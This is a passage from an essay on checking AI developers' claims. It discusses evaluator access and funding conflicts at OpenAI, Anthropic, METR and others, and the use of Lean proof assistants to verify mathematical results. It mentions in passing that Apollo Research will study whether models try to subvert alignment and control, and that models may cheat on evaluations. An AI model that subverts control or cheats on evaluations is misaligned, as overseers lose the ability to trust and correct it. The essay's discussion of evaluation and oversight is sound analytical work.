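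OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

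The agreement partly makes up for these limits by allowing Apollo Research to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Even if they find nothing, readers will be able to learn what they were not allowed to examine.

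Funding is just as awkward. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on pleasing one company, but it wouldn't change who decides whether the evaluator is invited back.

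Donations can also come from people with a stake in the results. *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from unconditional gifts by Anthropic employees, and 6 percent from unconditional gifts by OpenAI employees. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That should make it easier for METR to walk away from a bad agreement, though it would still need access.

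Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard on conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time as the evaluation, but not those who recently left such a company or hope to join one. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI.

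He calls these evaluations "clearly captured", which is stronger than his examples support. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding but doesn't show that it is wrong. He learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so there was some transparency. But the checklist does have a gap, which would be easy to close because medical journals solved the same problem long ago.

These arrangements also don't cover most AI claims. OpenAI's assessors study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and nobody has asked them to check whether the benchmark charts in launch posts make fair comparisons.

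### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical claims can now be checked much more reliably before they are announced. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core of the program checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a famous mathematician, an anonymous user or an AI system.

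Human referees could not realistically check the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof. The day after it appeared, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called it a "claimed Lean proof" in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and put off discussing it until the next week. The independent endorsements came that same day. Readers might have waited years for endorsements of a conventional proof that long.

A computer-checked proof is also valid however many attempts it took, whereas a benchmark score that took 27 attempts is inflated. The number of attempts matters only if the developer also makes a claim about how good the AI is at mathematics. Testing that claim requires choosing the problems in advance, as Bloom did with his 68 conjectures.

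People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", then *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 is a counterexample. The computer will correctly accept it as a disproof of the statement it was given, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem. Readers also need to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions or unfinished steps, which Lean can list for them.

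The check doesn't establish that a result is new either. GPT-5 found solutions to ten old Erdős problems in the literature. A formal proof of one of them would have passed the check, but Weil's claim that the problems had been unsolved would still have been false. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is important, but they can now do so without first spending months looking for mistakes.

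Formal proofs can't check most claims about AI systems, because no proof can show how often a model will cheat or how many exam questions it will answer. But machine learning papers do contain theorems, and conferences could ask for formal proofs of the main ones. Anyone trying to formalize the false theorem about graphs in the ICLR 2021 paper would have got stuck at the faulty step. The theory in the 2022 ICML prize-winner might still have passed, because its critics complained that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. A proof assistant will accept any assumption written into the theorem, so a reviewer would still have to judge whether it was reasonable.
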